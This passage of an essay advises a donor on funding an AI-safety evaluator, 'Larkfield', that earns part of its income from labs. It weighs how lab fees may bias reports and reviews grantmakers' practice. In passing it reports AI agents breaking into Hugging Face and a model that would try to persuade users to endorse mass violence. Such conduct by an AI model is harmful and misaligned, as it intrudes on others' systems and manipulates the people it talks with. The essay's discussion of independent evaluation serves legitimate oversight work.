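The two unpublished reports could matter more. Suppose that Larkfield doesn't soften its findings, but labs block half of its alarms, and one clean report in ten goes unpublished for ordinary reasons such as a cancelled launch. Out of 1,000 tests, 164 would produce no public report, and 84 of those would concern dangerous models. So if a donor knew that Larkfield had tested a model and published nothing, the chance that the model was dangerous would be about 51%. If Larkfield had published a clean report, the chance would still be 5%. A donor who doesn't know which tests took place can't use this, so it is worth asking Larkfield for a list of every model it has tested, including those it never reported on publicly.

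### Why an alarming report keeps its force

If Larkfield never raises false alarms, an alarming report proves that the model is dangerous, however often Larkfield softens other findings. Real evaluators make mistakes, but the conclusion mostly holds, because softening makes alarms rarer without making them less reliable. Suppose Larkfield wrongly finds a danger in 5% of safe models. With no softening, it would publish 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 80% of its alarms would be right. If it softened half of all alarms, it would publish 80 correct ones and 20 false ones, and 80% would still be right.

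If anything, a warning about a paying client deserves a little more trust, because Larkfield would probably check it harder before risking the contract. The donor can therefore give full weight to the criticism of Lab B and less to the clean report on Lab A.

This only works for findings that the client would prefer to hide, and it may not want to hide a report that its model is frighteningly capable. Larkfield could also have reasons to be too harsh, since Lab B competes with Lab A and might welcome bad news about it. Most of Larkfield's income comes from donors, some of whom probably give because they fear AI. If a wish to please them raised its false alarms from 40 to 80 per 1,000 models, only 67% of its alarms would be correct.

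### Whether the gift replaces a lab's money

Whether to give Larkfield money is a separate question from how far to trust its reports. Suppose Larkfield would spend the $500,000 on testing Lab A's next model without charge. If Lab A would otherwise have paid for the test, the gift only saves a rich company half a million dollars. If the donor thinks there is a 70% chance that Lab A would have paid, the gift buys only about $150,000 of additional testing in expectation.

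If a donor replaced the fee, Larkfield would be somewhat more independent, because Lab A's share of its income would fall from 25% to about 17%. But Lab A would still decide whether Larkfield could test the model after that.

Standard pre-release tests are the work labs are most likely to pay for without a donor's help. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Once Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, a donor who pays for a required audit will almost certainly be replacing a lab's money.

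Other work is harder to sell to a lab:

Larkfield could use the gift to pay staff to write up results and argue over redactions, but the money can't buy a lab's permission to publish. A donation therefore achieves more if Larkfield tests models that are already public, which it can do without anyone's approval.

**Unwelcome topics.** A lab may act on a finding that it would not have paid for. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The largest, $500,000, went to the research nonprofit FAR.AI to test whether models manipulate people. Founders Pledge says Google is the only major lab whose published safety framework tracks manipulation as a formal capability, so the others have less reason to commission such tests. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade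 users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when users asked for the same thing directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

**Expensive tests.** *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes an evaluator, Canal, who would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to run a test responsibly. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. One lab dismissed the concern, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. Larkfield's whole gift would buy five to ten flaws. A donor could reasonably refuse to fund this, because the money would go to people who sell hacking tools.

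**Reserves.** If the donor gave $500,000 a year for three years and Larkfield saved all of it, it would have $1.5 million, enough to replace Lab A's fees for a year. It could then publish a harsh report without laying people off the following month. If Larkfield put the reserve into AI stocks, a crash that made labs cut their testing budgets would also shrink the reserve. Transluce doesn't hold shares in AI developers or any other asset tied directly to their value.

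**Refusing a contract.** An evaluator that needs next month's fee has to accept the lab's terms. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood the $36m the previous November, and a group with that much money from elsewhere can walk away if the lab's conditions are bad. OpenAI could easily have hired a consultancy instead, but the consultancy would have been reporting on one of its client's worst incidents.

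So the donor should ask Larkfield what work the donation would fund that neither lab would pay for, and whether it has ever turned down a contract. If Larkfield says it would use the money to offer Lab A a discount, the donor should give to someone else.

### Research groups and advocates

Lab money does less harm to a group whose results anyone can check. Suppose a research group softens half of its awkward findings, as in the third row of the table, but outsiders rerun its experiments and expose four out of five of the softened ones. Only a tenth of the awkward findings would then stay hidden, and a clean result would leave about a 7% chance of danger instead of 13%. This protection works only if outsiders do the checking and the group releases enough data. Outsiders also can't rerun experiments that the group avoided because a lab wouldn't like them.

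For such a group, the donor should worry less about biased results and more about which questions the group has the money to study. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. A lab has little reason to pay for a tool that shows its rivals and regulators how fast the industry is building. Some of Epoch AI's other work is harder to check because outsiders can't see all the FrontierMath problems, so a donor should apply the evaluator's standard to that work.

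A donor also has to consider whether other donors would pay. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI another $22.7 million for general support. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all, but by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Some of that may cover later years, and researchers' salaries have been rising. Even so, someone who gives METR $10,000 now is probably funding plans that would go ahead anyway.

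Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026, though many are best guesses and some of the money may be counted twice. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, so part of the growth that might seem to reduce reliance on lab money is itself tied to a lab.

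Labs rarely fund advocacy groups that criticise them, so a donation to one is unlikely to replace money a lab would have given. Readers also know that a campaigner has a point of view and can judge the argument accordingly, which they can't do with a test whose transcripts they never see. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that donors should move their money to political advocacy, because research nonprofits are well funded and advocacy is not. It accepts that American donors would lose a tax deduction, since charities that can offer one face strict limits on lobbying.

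The lost deduction is a modest cost if the argument about funding is right. A donor who saves 35% in tax on a deductible gift can give $10,000 to a research charity at the same after-tax cost as giving $6,500 to a campaign group. The campaign group's work would have to be about 1.5 times as valuable per dollar to make up for this. That seems plausible for a small group that can't pay its staff, but less so for one that already has a rich backer.

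Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises safety campaigners for paying for election spending through groups that don't have to name their donors. A lab might quietly support rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, so having no contracts with labs doesn't prove that an advocacy group is independent of them. The donor should ask the group to name its largest backers, and should be warier if it refuses than if an evaluator declines to reveal one fee.

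### How grantmakers have treated lab income

Grantmakers and charity recommenders seldom discuss lab income when they publish their reasons, and when they do mention labs, they have often treated the relationship as a good sign. In 2023, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, recommended METR and listed METR's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic among the positive indicators of its cost-effectiveness. It reasonably called the partnerships a proof of concept, but didn't consider whether needing those partners might also make METR gentler with them, as METR later admitted it might.

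Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, rated dozens of groups, drawing partly on his work as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances. He wrote of METR: "In an ideal world the labs would be fully funding METR, but they're not." He is right that labs ought to bear the cost, but if METR took all its income from them, it would have a bigger conflict of interest than Larkfield has, and readers should discount its clean reports more heavily. A levy that labs couldn't withdraw would fit his ideal better than fees.

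Mowshowitz's entries for Apollo Research and Transluce don't mention lab income, although Apollo generally charges the organisations it works for. He also suggests that lab employees are especially well placed to fund technical research, because they understand it and can help with access. Their expertise is a good reason to want their opinion, but METR now refuses their money, and it would add to Larkfield's 35%. He does disclose that one group on his list helps to fund his writing. He could usefully have asked the groups he recommended to disclose their own conflicts.

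Founders Pledge doesn't mention lab income in its account of the five grants, which came to about $1.2 million. FAR.AI's link to Google seems worth mentioning, because FAR.AI had also won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Google helped to set up. The link does little harm to the argument here, since Founders Pledge relied on a damaging finding about Google's model, and money connected to Google would, if anything, have discouraged such a finding. FAR.AI has presented its mix of funders as a protection, saying in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it can grow while keeping its independence.

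The largest grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has written more about access than about fees. In a 2025 call for proposals, it warned that outside evaluators already had trouble getting into labs' systems and that tighter security would make this worse. It wanted better technical tools and audit procedures so that independent scrutiny could continue. Access may well be the more urgent problem, because an evaluator that can't see the model has a low d, whoever pays it.

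Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has since given a reason why labs should not pay for everything. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He sees charitable money as building expertise that governments can hire once they are ready to regulate.

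The difficulty is where future charitable money will come from. Smith's article puts new giving at roughly $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, which Anthropic did in November 2026. Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient Giving, though Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". TNW points out that if AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink when the case for checking them was getting stronger. Bak-Coleman would add that the public may not trust the checkers even while they are funded.

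Grantmakers may weigh all this in private, but most publish only a few paragraphs on each grant, and a donor can't rely on a judgement that hasn't been published. If a large funder supports Larkfield, the donor should ask the funder whether it considered the labs' share of Larkfield's income and what it concluded.

### What to do about Larkfield

On the public facts, Larkfield looks worth supporting, but not with a gift for general running costs. Adding $500,000 to its $6 million would only lower the labs' share from 35% to 32%, and Larkfield might spend the money on tests Lab A would otherwise have bought. A better gift would be $500,000 a year for three years, restricted to a reserve and tests of public models on subjects Larkfield chooses. The donor should have no say over the findings, because paying for alarming findings would also create a conflict.

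Before signing, the donor should work through the checklist of safeguards and ask why the two reports were never published. If the reason is that Lab B cancelled two launches, there is no cause for concern. If both reports warned of problems with Lab A's models and Larkfield dropped them without objecting, its clean reports on Lab A would be nearly worthless, and the donor should not make the gift. If a contract stops Larkfield from answering, Larkfield could ask Lab A for permission to say only whether the results were clean. If Lab A refused, that would be a bad sign about Lab A and a reason to make a smaller gift until Larkfield had negotiated better terms.

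The donor should also agree with Larkfield on what would end the support. Sensible triggers might be Lab A's share rising above 40%, or a second model that Larkfield tests and never mentions. If Larkfield loses its contract with Lab A because of a harsh report, the donor should instead strengthen its support, and could promise in advance to pay any remaining years' money at once. If that happened in the first year, Larkfield would get $1 million immediately, enough to replace Lab A's fees for eight months.
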